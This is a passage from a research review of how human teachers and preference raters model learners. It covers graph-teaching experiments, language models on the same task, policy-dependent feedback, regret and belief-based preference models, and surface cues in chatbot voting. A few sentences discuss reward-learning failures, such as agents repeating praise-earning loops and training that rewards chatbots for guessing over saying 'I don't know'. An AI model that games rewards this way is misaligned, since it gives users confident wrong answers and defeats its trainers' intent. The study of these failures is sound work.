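This is good evidence that many people who don't mentalize unprompted can do so, but weaker evidence about why they don't. The researchers argue, in line with resource-rational analysis, that mentalizing takes effort and the added step makes it easier. But the instructions for the inference step also explain the reasoning, for example that a learner who knew a better edge would have used it. If the human participants read similar explanations, some may have been learning a method that hadn't occurred to them. The test also had only five trials and came straight after training,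 so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through weeks of work.

### Language models on the same task

Harootonian and colleagues gave a dozen language models the graphs from Experiments 1 and 3 as text, listing the edges, points and the learner's path. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and older and smaller systems. Each run through an experiment counted as one simulated teacher, and most models completed 30 to 40 runs of Experiment 1. Each simulated teacher could see its earlier trials in the conversation, as a person might remember them, but received no feedback.

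Most models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, which also best fitted most of their choices, and they showed much less sign of heuristics than people did. The exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each of these, different strategies best fitted different simulated teachers, as was the case with the human participants. GPT-4o's scores were the closest to people's in both level and spread.

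The models also tended to score lower on the graphs where people scored lower. Across the 20 graphs, seven models' scores correlated with people's at about 0.76 to 0.89, and two more models' scores at around 0.5. The scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation with people's. Some graphs are therefore probably harder than others, even for teachers who mentalize.

Scaffolding didn't reliably help the models. They correctly marked the edges they were told to mark, either those the learner probably lacked (inference scaffolding) or those with high rewards (reward scaffolding). But they didn't consistently teach better on the test after inference scaffolding, and several taught worse after scaffolding of either kind, most clearly after reward scaffolding. Some taught worse even during training, immediately after marking the right edges.

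Part of the reason may be that most models had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that language models may not have the need to save effort that leads people to use heuristics, so a step that makes reasoning easier for people needn't help models. They also suggest that the models did the marking as a separate task and didn't use the result when choosing an edge. They propose testing the effort explanation by limiting the models' time or how much text they can produce, which should push the models towards simpler rules if the explanation is right.

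These models were prompted to help a student and given the student's path. Some developers use AI judges in place of human raters, but a model asked which of two answers is better is not told to help a student, so these results are not evidence that AI judges consider what a learner needs.

### Other evidence that people adapt to learners

The split between mentalizing and heuristic teachers could be specific to graph puzzles. Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a different task in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*. They scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach learners the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. The model that best described these choices picks the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right answer.

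The teachers also predicted how well learners would do, and their predictions closely tracked the performance of 140 other people who saw the examples. Activity in several brain regions with specialised roles in social thinking, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides, followed the model's estimate of how strongly a learner should believe the correct answer.

Accurate predictions about real learners are harder to explain by a rule that happens to give good advice, and the brain data also suggest that teachers track what learners believe. But 28 people is a small sample, and a brain region that responds in social tasks may have more than one function. Asking teachers to predict a learner's success may also have encouraged them to think about the learner, much as inference scaffolding does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can track a learner's beliefs than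 that they do so without a prompt.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with a total of 312 adults. In the first, teachers chose examples to suit what the learner already knew, and changed their examples in response to the learner's feedback. In the second, learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't match their knowledge. A teacher in the graph task has to infer everything from one path, which is harder than responding to a learner who can signal confusion.

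Feedback to the teacher may also matter. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, Payne, Bird and Catmur report two studies, of 142 and 90 people, in which telling participants how accurately they had inferred others' mental states made their inferences more accurate. Participants in the graph task had no such feedback, so their results may understate how well people would teach if they could see the effects of their advice.

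### Does teaching need mindreading at all?

Some psychologists would say that a person who applies the reward heuristic isn't teaching. Sidney Strauss and others hold that teaching depends on mentalizing, because a teacher must understand that the learner knows less or has something wrong. Others define teaching by its effect: a knowledgeable individual teaches if it changes its behaviour, to its own disadvantage or without immediate benefit to itself, and this helps a novice to learn. By this definition, some ants and meerkats teach.

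Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, review evidence on both sides and argue that mindreading is one of several abilities useful for teaching, and often not the main one. Between the ages of three and six, children in industrialised societies get better at fitting their teaching to the learner as they come to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. *The influence of children’s theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a more recent study of siblings in two-child Chinese families, similarly found that children who scored higher on mindreading tests used more cognitive strategies and gave more positive feedback when they taught.

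Correlations like these may have another explanation, because tests of mindreading also draw on executive functions, such as holding information in mind and suppressing an impulse. Brandl and colleagues describe a study in which American children aged three and a half to five and a half learned a board game and then taught it to an adult. The researchers measured mindreading and executive function separately. Both predicted how well the children taught, but executive function predicted it better.

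Children also don't always use what they know about the learner. In other experiments that Brandl and colleagues cite, three- to six-year-olds could say which of two puppets knew how to play a game, but were no more likely to teach the puppet that didn't. They evidently lacked the habit of acting on what they knew. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, found that four- and five-year-olds could infer knowledge from behaviour even when superficial cues were the same for everyone. Adults who use the reward heuristic probably have this basic ability too, though applying it to a graph with 17 edges is much harder.

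One adult study in the review is closer to what raters do. Participants in the UK learned which of four keys to press for each of four colours, then taught another person by saying whether each response was right or wrong. Activity in the teachers' anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in learning from one's own mistakes, tracked the prediction error of the pupil's response. Prediction error is the difference between an action's outcome and the goal. Brandl and colleagues see this as a sign that teaching uses basic learning processes that people share with many animals. A teacher can help a pupil by marking an answer wrong, without asking why the pupil chose it.

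Brandl and colleagues accept that adults often represent what their pupils think, so their argument is mainly about how central this is to teaching. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, similarly argue that traditional accounts confuse the purpose of teaching, which is to promote learning, with how teachers achieve it. They think these accounts overlook simple mechanisms, including heuristics like those behind teaching in some animals. If they are right, a rater can give useful feedback without thinking about the learner. The graph experiments suggest that such feedback will be less useful when the option that looks best on the surface doesn't address the gap in the learner's knowledge.

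### From a fitted model to a mental process

More than one way of thinking can lead to the same choices, so a person whose choices fit the Bayes-optimal teacher may not be mentalizing.

In the constructed example, a teacher could find (5,7) by looking at the end of the learner's path and checking whether the previous node leads anywhere better. This "fix the last step" rule uses the learner's behaviour but doesn't require the teacher to work out what the learner knows. A teacher may also find (5,7) using the combined heuristic, which favours big numbers near the bottom of the graph. Under that heuristic, (5,7) beats (1,5) if each step down the graph counts for more than one point of reward. The researchers included the combined heuristic in their comparison but not the last-step rule, so the comparison doesn't show how that rule ranks against the other models.

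The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for giving high probability to the choices a person made and penalises it for each number they had to estimate. The Bayes-optimal teacher and the reward heuristic each have one such number, β, so the comparison between them depends only on how well they predict. Suppose that, over 40 trials, the first gives a typical choice a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. Their BICs then differ by 2 × 40 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 15 points, which statisticians would usually call very strong evidence for the first model. But on a typical trial, that model would still give 40% of the probability to choices the person didn't make.

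A high teaching score doesn't settle the matter either. The score is based on the Bayes-optimal teacher model's values, so it measures much the same thing as how well a person fits that model. Someone who often picks the edges the model ranks highest will tend to do well on both.

The results from language models show that a good fit proves little about the process behind it. Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could have learned a sophisticated mapping from paths and rewards to good advice without representing the learner's knowledge. They recommend using graphs designed to defeat such shortcuts, and learners who plan in unusual ways. The same warning applies to people, though they have had less practice at imitating good answers in text. Psychologists have a similar disagreement over whether people take another's perspective automatically. In *Submentalizing*, Gardner and Thorn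 (2024) describe the challenge that the apparent perspective-taking is only a shift of attention.

The scaffolding experiment is the best evidence that some participants were mentalizing. Asking people what the learner didn't know and asking them about rewards changed their later teaching in opposite directions, as we would expect if each request strengthened the corresponding way of thinking. Someone who used only the rule about the last step might still have improved after inference scaffolding, because marking unknown edges draws attention to better moves the learner missed. But together with the brain data and the accurate predictions in Vélez and colleagues' experiment, the result makes it likely that people sometimes reason about a learner's knowledge when they teach.

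It is harder to tell whether the heuristic teachers were saving effort. The claim that mentalizing takes more effort is based on what the computation seems to require, and participants' choices alone don't show how hard they worked. A participant who misunderstood the learner, or never thought to ask what it knew, could make the same choices as one who saw the better method and avoided it. Clearer instructions might help the first participant, while the second might need more time or a better reason to use that method.

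The task also tests only a simple kind of mentalizing. The learner knows only some of the true edges but never believes in an edge that doesn't exist, so a teacher needs only what Quillien and Taylor-Davies call factive mindreading, which leaves out false beliefs. Some participants apparently didn't do even this, and teaching a learner with false beliefs would require more mentalizing.

### How preference comparison differs

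The graph task differs from ordinary preference comparison in ways that affect how likely people are to think about the learner and whether doing so helps.

| | Graph Teaching task | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Help the learner earn more points | Say which output is better |
| Options | Any edge in the graph | Two outputs supplied by the system |
| Checking | All points and edges are on the screen | The rater may have to check facts, run code or read sources |
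| Evidence about the learner | One path, the best it could find with what it knows | Two outputs, partly the result of chance |
| The learner's possible gaps | Missing edges | Missing facts, false beliefs and weak skills |
| Effect of the feedback | The learner adds the edge and plans again | Training combines the choice with thousands of others |
| The next trial | A new learner | Often the same system, or a later version of it |

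Several of these differences suggest that raters will model the learner less than the participants did. Teachers in the graph task didn't have to check anything, because they could see every reward and every edge, and they were asked to help the learner. Some still used a rule that didn't take the learner into account. A rater who has to check a drug dose has less time and attention left for the learner, and nobody has asked her to help it.

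The inference is also harder for someone rating a chatbot. The graph learner always takes the best path it knows, so missing a better path once can prove that it lacks an edge. A chatbot may give the wrong dose once and the right one on the next attempt, so a single mistake is much weaker evidence. Schoolteachers have a similar problem. According to *Processing Probability Information in Nonnumerical Settings*, which concerns how teachers judge students' abilities, a teacher who tries to infer a student's thinking from the student's work usually arrives at several hypotheses, some more plausible than others, and no firm diagnosis.

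Participants in the graph task started over with each learner, but a rater who sees the same chatbot for six weeks could come to know its usual mistakes. She would then need less effort to think about what it can and can't do, and might do so without trying.

In the graph task, a teacher can only gain by modelling the learner correctly, because the right answer is by definition the edge that helps the learner most. In a preference comparison, modelling the learner can do harm as well as good. If she picks the answer with the slightly wrong dose because it asks about other medicines, the reward model may learn to favour answers that ask that question, but it may also learn to favour the wrong dose.

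## Do preference raters consider what the system can do, and should they?

Some teachers in the graph task overlooked the learner, even though their only job was to help it. By contrast, people who score behaviour one action at a time sometimes let the learner's record affect their scores. Whether this is a fault depends on how the learning algorithm uses the scores. Most of the evidence comes from games and driving scenes, and only part of it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

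### The same step, praised or punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. Participants first learned whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest safe path. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, labeled with punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise, treats).

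The researchers had scripted each dog's moves. In the first two runs the dogs behaved as described, and in the third they all took the roundabout route. Trainers gave the first step of that third run a median score of 24 if their dog had been bad, −23.5 if it had been alright and −18 if it had been good. The step was the same in every case, so the difference must have come from what the trainers had learned to expect.

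MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and feedback is policy-dependent when the score for an action changes with how the agent has been behaving. They model it with the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and π (pi) is the agent's policy. Q is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a and then follows its policy. V is the total it expects if it follows its policy from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than following the policy.

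Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. If the dog nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 and earns praise. That advantage falls to about −5, and the same action earns a scolding, once the dog nearly always takes the best one. Praise for the best action shrinks from 10 towards 0 as the dog adopts it.

The data fit this account only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual alright behaviour has an advantage of zero, but trainers gave that step clearly negative scores, perhaps because two runs of training had produced no improvement. Scores for alright and good dogs also didn't differ significantly.

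An algorithm that treats each score as a fixed measure of the action will learn the wrong lesson from such trainers. If one trainer gave the roundabout step 24 early on and −18 later, the average would be 3, close to the slider's "do nothing" point, although the trainer had a clear opinion both times. Fading praise causes a similar problem, because the algorithm may treat silence about a mastered skill as a low score and unlearn the skill. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case of this in an earlier algorithm, TAMER. An agent that tries to maximize praise may also keep repeating a loop of moves that earns praise and never reach the goal.

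The researchers' own algorithm, COACH, treats a score as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. It makes the action more or less likely accordingly, so it benefits when scores change as the agent's behaviour changes. The researchers used COACH to teach a small robot five behaviours. The trainer has to watch the agent and judge how it usually behaves, which is a form of modelling the learner but takes less effort than working out what the learner knows.

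A preference comparison removes part of the effect. When two actions start from the same situation, V, the value the rater expected, is the same for both and cancels out. Q also depends on the policy, because it includes what the agent does next, and that part doesn't cancel. The rater's view of the agent can therefore still affect her choice if the agent will have to deal with the consequences of the action.

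### Three models of what the rater compares

Researchers who study preferences in games and robotics usually show people two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. Three models of how people answer all use the Bradley-Terry formula with β set to 1, but each uses a different quantity, G, to compare the clips.

| Model | G, added up over the steps of the segment | What the rater has to consider |
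|---|---|---|
| Partial return | r(s, a) | The rewards within the clip |
| Regret | Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) | What a perfect agent could have achieved |
| Belief-based | Qᵇ(s, a) − Vᵇ(s) | What she thinks this agent would achieve |

The asterisk marks values for an agent that plays perfectly from then on, and b marks values for an agent that plays as the rater believes it will.

Most work assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this assumption gives implausible answers. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has happened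 yet, so people should tend to prefer it. Their alternative model uses regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Escaping with a scrape was the best the second car could do, so its clip has no regret and the regret model favours it.

They compared the models using preferences that online workers gave about a delivery game. In the game, a vehicle usually loses a point for each move, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and the reward functions the researchers learned with it also led to better behaviour in the game.

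The regret model assumes that the rater can recognise perfect play, though Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when she has little expertise. It also assumes that she holds the agent to that standard even if the agent will never reach it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a belief-based model, in which the rater imagines how this particular agent will continue. Her view of what the agent can do is called a capability belief. If she believes it will play perfectly, the two models make the same predictions.

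### How a rater can teach the wrong choice

Dandekar and colleagues analyse a simple game that shows why raters' beliefs about what an agent can do matter. The agent can take a safe route, worth 0 points, or a risky one, where it wins 10 points if it plays well and loses 10 if it doesn't. A perfect agent would win on the risky route. This agent loses there 70% of the time, so the route is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 points to it on average, and it should take the safe one.

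Suppose a rater compares the two opening moves. If she assumes perfect play, the risky move is worth 10 points more than the safe one, and under the formula she picks it more than 99.99% of the time. If she knows how often the agent loses, the risky move is worth 4 points less, and she picks it about 2% of the time. Under partial return she would choose at random, because neither opening move earns anything by itself.

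In this game, she needs only a rough idea of the agent's ability, which takes far less effort than a detailed model of the learner. If she thinks the agent wins a fraction p of the time, she values the risky route at 20p − 10 points, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Someone who thinks the agent wins 10% of the time therefore teaches it the same choice as someone who knows the true figure is 30%.

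Showing the rater how each run ended doesn't always solve the problem. If she goes by outcomes, she will rank a win above the safe route and the safe route above a loss, whatever the odds. Knox and colleagues use a similar game, with an even chance of winning, to show what these rankings leave out. If a loss costs 10 points, the risk is worth taking when a win is worth 11 but not when it is worth 9. A perfectly consistent rater who goes by outcomes gives the same rankings in both cases. An algorithm can work out how much a win is worth to her only if she sometimes picks the worse outcome, and does so more often when two outcomes are close in value.

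If the developer recovers the right rewards, further training can teach the agent to act within its limits. An agent that tries the risky route and keeps losing will learn to avoid it, even if the rater never considered the agent's ability.

Raters should consider the ability the agent will have after training. If training will raise its success rate from 30% to 80%, the risky route will be worth 6 points, and the rater should favour it even though she has mostly seen the agent lose. A rater who responds to how a system has behaved so far, as the dog trainers did with the dog, may steer it away from things it could soon do well.

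### How much a mistaken belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove that a rater's mistaken belief about what the agent can do reduces the agent's total return by at most δ/(1 − γ). Here δ measures how far that belief is from the agent's real capabilities, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A simplified version shows where a limit of this form comes from. Suppose the agent trained on her preferences always picks an action worth at most δ less than the best it could manage in that situation, counting everything that would follow. Its losses over time then add up to no more than

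δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

If δ is 1 point, the agent can lose at most 10 points when γ = 0.9 and 100 points when γ = 0.99. Small misjudgements can therefore cause larger losses in tasks where the distant future matters.

This reasoning assumes that the rater's choices follow the belief-based model and that there are enough of them for the algorithm to recover the values she has in mind without error. It also assumes that the agent acts on those values as well as its abilities allow, and that the limit δ holds in every situation the agent meets, including ones the rater never saw. Real preference data won't fully meet these conditions, so nobody could use the formula to calculate the loss in an actual project. The formula still gives a reason to think that more accurate beliefs make large losses less likely.

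The researchers' simulations mostly support this. In a grid world, they varied how error-prone the agent was and how error-prone a simulated rater believed it to be. The agent usually did best when the rater's belief was accurate. The one exception was an agent with an error setting of 0.1, which did better when the belief was wrong. This isn't very surprising, since different beliefs can lead to the same choices, as they do in the game with the risky route. But the simulations don't show whether people use beliefs about an agent's capability, because the researchers programmed the simulated raters to use them.

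### Changing what people think an agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues tested this with people, using driving scenes. They primed one group to expect a capable agent and another to expect a fallible one, and left a third unprimed. They recruited 259 people, kept 146 after exclusions and analysed 46 in each group.

The two primed groups differed significantly in their preferences (reported p-values of 0.033 and 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if we drew one person at random from each group and ignored ties, the two would differ in the direction of the overall effect about two times in three. The effect is modest, but it came from a simple intervention rather than long experience with the agent.

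The group with no priming didn't differ significantly from either of the others. So the experiment shows that capability beliefs can affect preferences, but not what raters assume when nobody tells them anything. They might expect perfect play, expect typical human ability, or not think about the agent at all. The researchers also dropped 44% of the people they recruited, so the sample may not represent ordinary raters well.

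### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

A rater can know exactly how capable an agent is and still misjudge what its actions will lead to. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen, West and Zhang, reports a randomised experiment on this with 211 people, nearly all connected to Arizona State University. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. They never saw her carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

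The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Elfie's goal was the same for everyone. Participants then rated how likely she was to slip on a route close to the edge, and gave feedback in three games. In one they picked the better of two routes, in another they corrected a route by dragging points on it, and in the third they placed obstacles to interrupt Elfie's plan and make her replan.

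In the researchers' model of slippery ground, a step beside a hole has a one-in-three chance of sliding towards it. Falling in loses 100 points, while each extra step loses only 1, so a rater who believes the ground is slippery has good reason to prefer a long detour. If the ground is actually dry and the algorithm assumes she knows this, it will learn that she likes long routes or dislikes edges for their own sake.

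Shaheen and colleagues found that the message had a large effect on feedback. Among participants who saw pictures of dry grass, the message about stable ground moved feedback towards the direct routes by about 1.07 standard deviations compared with the message about slippery ground. About 0.59 of this came through the participants' own ratings of the risk. Among those who saw pictures of ice, the total effect was about 0.99, of which 0.33 came through the ratings. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

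The risk ratings didn't account for the whole effect. Some participants may have chosen the route they thought the message was meant to encourage, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose. A five-point scale may also have measured people's beliefs too crudely. The researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the beliefs, so people who saw more danger may have been more cautious in general, though the analysis took account of their beliefs and behaviour before the message.

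Shaheen and colleagues treat beliefs about the environment as separate from beliefs about what the system can do, but in practice a rater may not separate them. A rater who thinks "Elfie will slip" could be thinking about the ground or about Elfie, and would give the same advice either way.

### How far this applies to comparing text

Raters' mistaken beliefs about the world affect their judgments of text most directly. A rater who wrongly thinks that a painkiller is dangerous with coffee will prefer the answer that warns against coffee. The reward model will then learn to favour the warning, because nothing in the data shows that her choice was based on a factual mistake. This can happen with a single answer, even if the rater never thinks about the chatbot.

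What raters believe the system can do matters less when they compare single answers. If a rater compares two complete replies to the same prompt and nothing follows, Q is just the value of the reply, so partial return, regret and the belief-based model all predict the same choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that most preference training of language models is of this kind, which largely removes the differences between the preference models.

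The differences return when the conversation continues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one reply immediately gives a standard dose, which is worth 5 points to the user, and another asks which other medicines she takes. If the chatbot uses her answer well, the conversation will be worth 10 points, and if it confuses the drugs, −10. Two raters who want the same thing for the user can prefer different replies only because they disagree about how well the chatbot will do. A rater who thinks it will use her answer well 90% of the time values the question at 8 points and prefers it. One who thinks it will do so 60% of the time values the question at 2 points and prefers the immediate answer.

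The rater's beliefs about what the system can do matter more for chatbots because of how they are usually trained. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained each reply to maximise its own score, as if later turns didn't matter (γ = 0 in the formula). They argue that this makes sense if raters judge replies by regret, because the score for a reply then already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation. By the same reasoning, if raters rely on beliefs about what the system can do, the score includes any mistakes in those beliefs. An agent in a game can find out by trial that it loses on the risky route, but training a chatbot this way doesn't correct such mistakes, because the results of later turns don't count towards the score of the earlier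 reply.

Which model of preference the raters followed matters if developers add up scores over many steps, as they may want to in longer tasks. Knox and colleagues studied what happens when an algorithm treats regret-based preferences as reports of reward. In theory, the best behaviour stays the same as long as the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. But comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so they can't establish where zero is. If the scores along some loop add up to more than zero, the agent can gain by repeating it forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent has an incentive to finish as soon as possible, even in tasks where it should keep going. In their simulations the mistake was usually less harmful than one might expect, but they warn against relying on this.

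Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, developers had not yet widely adopted comparisons of whole multi-turn conversations. The results from games will become more relevant if raters start to judge parts of long conversations, or the early steps of a task that an AI agent must finish by itself.

Even single answers may involve a version of the risky route. Suppose a chatbot correctly guesses the answer to an obscure question, while its other reply is "I don't know." A rater who checks the facts will pick the guess. But if the chatbot guesses right on only 30% of such questions, and the reward model can't distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones, training on that choice will encourage more guessing. A rater who knew the chatbot's record might have preferred "I don't know." This is an inference from the game, and the experiments with Elfie and driving scenes don't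 test it.

### Reporting quality or teaching the system

A rater who knows something about the system still has to decide whether to be literal or pedagogic, in the terms of Milli and Dragan. They rank the four ways in which people and robots can be paired. Writing U for how well the pair does:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

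A literal robot assumes that the person is being literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. The first and last inequalities hold because each robot, by definition, responds in the best possible way to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.

Their example of walking on the grass shows why one mistake is worse than the other. When walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the pavement half the time and a pedagogic person never does. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden, while a pedagogic robot becomes certain of it. If the person was teaching, the literal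 robot is right but not confident enough. If she just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot is certain of something that may be false.

People also don't reliably behave as a pedagogic robot's model predicts. Of the participants in the teaching condition, 70% fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Of the other participants, 90% fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group of teachers with that 70% mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. An algorithm could try to estimate how pedagogic each person is, but Milli and Dragan prove with a small counterexample that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can still be worse at inferring what they want.

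Standard preference training corresponds to the literal robot. In the ranking, a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, but only because Milli and Dragan define a pedagogic person as someone whose choices help the literal robot. The ranking therefore doesn't show that raters should try to teach, since people who try don't always make choices that help. The dog trainers were trying to teach, and their changing scores would help COACH but hinder an algorithm designed for fixed ones.

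A rater who picks a flawed answer because it might teach the system a good habit faces the same difficulty. She can't see how the reward model generalises, and in ordinary annotation nobody tells her. Some people seem to try to teach the system anyway. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they wanted it to follow.

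For single answers, a rater who ignores the learner does what the standard model requires and saves herself a good deal of effort. Ignoring the learner is a mistake when an output's value depends on what the system does next and later training won't correct the error, as with the question about other medicines.

Even then, the rater needs only a rough idea of how often the system will succeed after training, and she doesn't have to work out what it knows. The developer can estimate that success rate much better than she can, and could either tell her the estimate or let the conversation continue and show her how it ends. The driving experiment suggests that a little information can shift preferences, so a wrong estimate from the developer could mislead many raters in the same direction.

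## What do raters use in place of careful checking?

A rater who ignores the learner still has to decide which answer is better. If she doesn't check the facts, she has to rely on surface cues, such as how long an answer is or how sure it sounds. These cues are quick to see but may not reflect quality.

Raters may favour a surface cue because it saves effort or because they like it. Many people find a tidy layout easier to use, and a developer may want to know that. A single choice can't show which reason applies, but a second choice by the same rater might, if she has more time or is given the facts. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick the long painkiller answer with the wrong dose, and only 15 still pick it once they know the right dose. The other 45 had probably relied on length or tone instead of checking the dose. Most of the evidence is less direct, because researchers have usually measured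 or varied a cue without asking the same rater to choose again.

### How much of each answer do raters read?

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 online workers compare chatbot answers on a screen where the text was blurred. Moving the mouse over the words made them readable, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. Each worker judged ten pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and three workers judged each pair.

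Raters often decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. In 54% of trials they reread something, most often the answer they chose.

Stopping early can be sensible, even if it looks like a way to save effort. If the opening of an answer misses the question, the rest is unlikely to make up for it, and the researchers suspect that raters often spot the worse answer early. But raters may also have rejected some answers because they stopped before the best part.

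Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming needn't harm data quality. But two raters can also agree because both stopped reading before they reached an error, such as a wrong dose. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the two answers more often, perhaps because those pairs were harder. A long reading time therefore doesn't show that a rater checked anything, since she may only have been unsure.

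Having to uncover the text may have made people skip more than usual. Eye-tracking lets people read ordinary text, though it needs special equipment. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and also found that they read preferred and non-preferred answers differently.

### Length and formatting

The largest recent analysis of these cues uses votes from the public. Compar:IA is a French government website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes that named a winner. They measured only the text that was visible when the person voted, and added differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry model:

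P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + Σ γ(f)Δ(f))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and s is the overall rating of the chatbot that wrote each answer. Δ(f) is the difference between the two answers on a feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ(f) is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Because each chatbot has its own rating, a good chatbot that uses a lot of bold doesn't by itself make bold look popular.

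The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, after accounting for the others. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words.

| Feature | All votes | After one question | After several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +11.0% | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +6.8% | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +8.3% | +10.9% | +7.7% |
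| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | +16.2% | +13.7% |

These effects are small for a single vote. An 11% rise in the odds raises a chatbot's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 52.6%. They matter more across many votes, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking.

Vocabulary variety had the strongest link to winning. Voters can notice it only by reading, so this is some evidence that they don't vote on layout alone, though varied vocabulary may partly reflect how specific an answer is. Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations, as we would expect if it shapes a first impression that weakens as people learn more about the answers. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

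The results for length also fit more than one explanation. Among shorter answers, a difference of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of being chosen by 44.6%, but among longer ones by only 6.3%. If people simply preferred the longer answer, length should matter about as much in both groups, so the pattern suggests that they want a complete answer and care less about extra text after that. But an extra paragraph is also easier to notice in a short answer, so people relying on a visual impression might produce the same pattern.

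If formatting were purely a distraction, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks and found no sign of such an improvement. With the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation was 0.717 before the adjustment and 0.703 after. The difference is well within the margin of error, so formatting might be a bias, part of what makes an answer good, or some of each.

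Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that settling this needs an experiment that varies presentation but keeps the content fixed. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a partial version, in which researchers randomly told chatbots to use bullet points and tracked what users looked at. But the instruction may also have changed what the chatbots said.

A well-controlled experiment on formatting would show that bold text wins votes, but not why. To find out, researchers could put the bold text in the worse answer and vary how long people have to decide. If the preference for bold text faded with more time, people were probably using it to save effort. If people who knew the content well still preferred bold text, they probably liked how it looked. Unlike paid raters, public voters aren't paid to work quickly, but nobody checks their votes.

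### Confident tone

The effect of tone on ratings is easier to interpret when raters are asked about facts, because liking a confident answer is no reason to call it accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others assertive, or made the language simple or complex. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, a second scored overall quality, and a third rated tone and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

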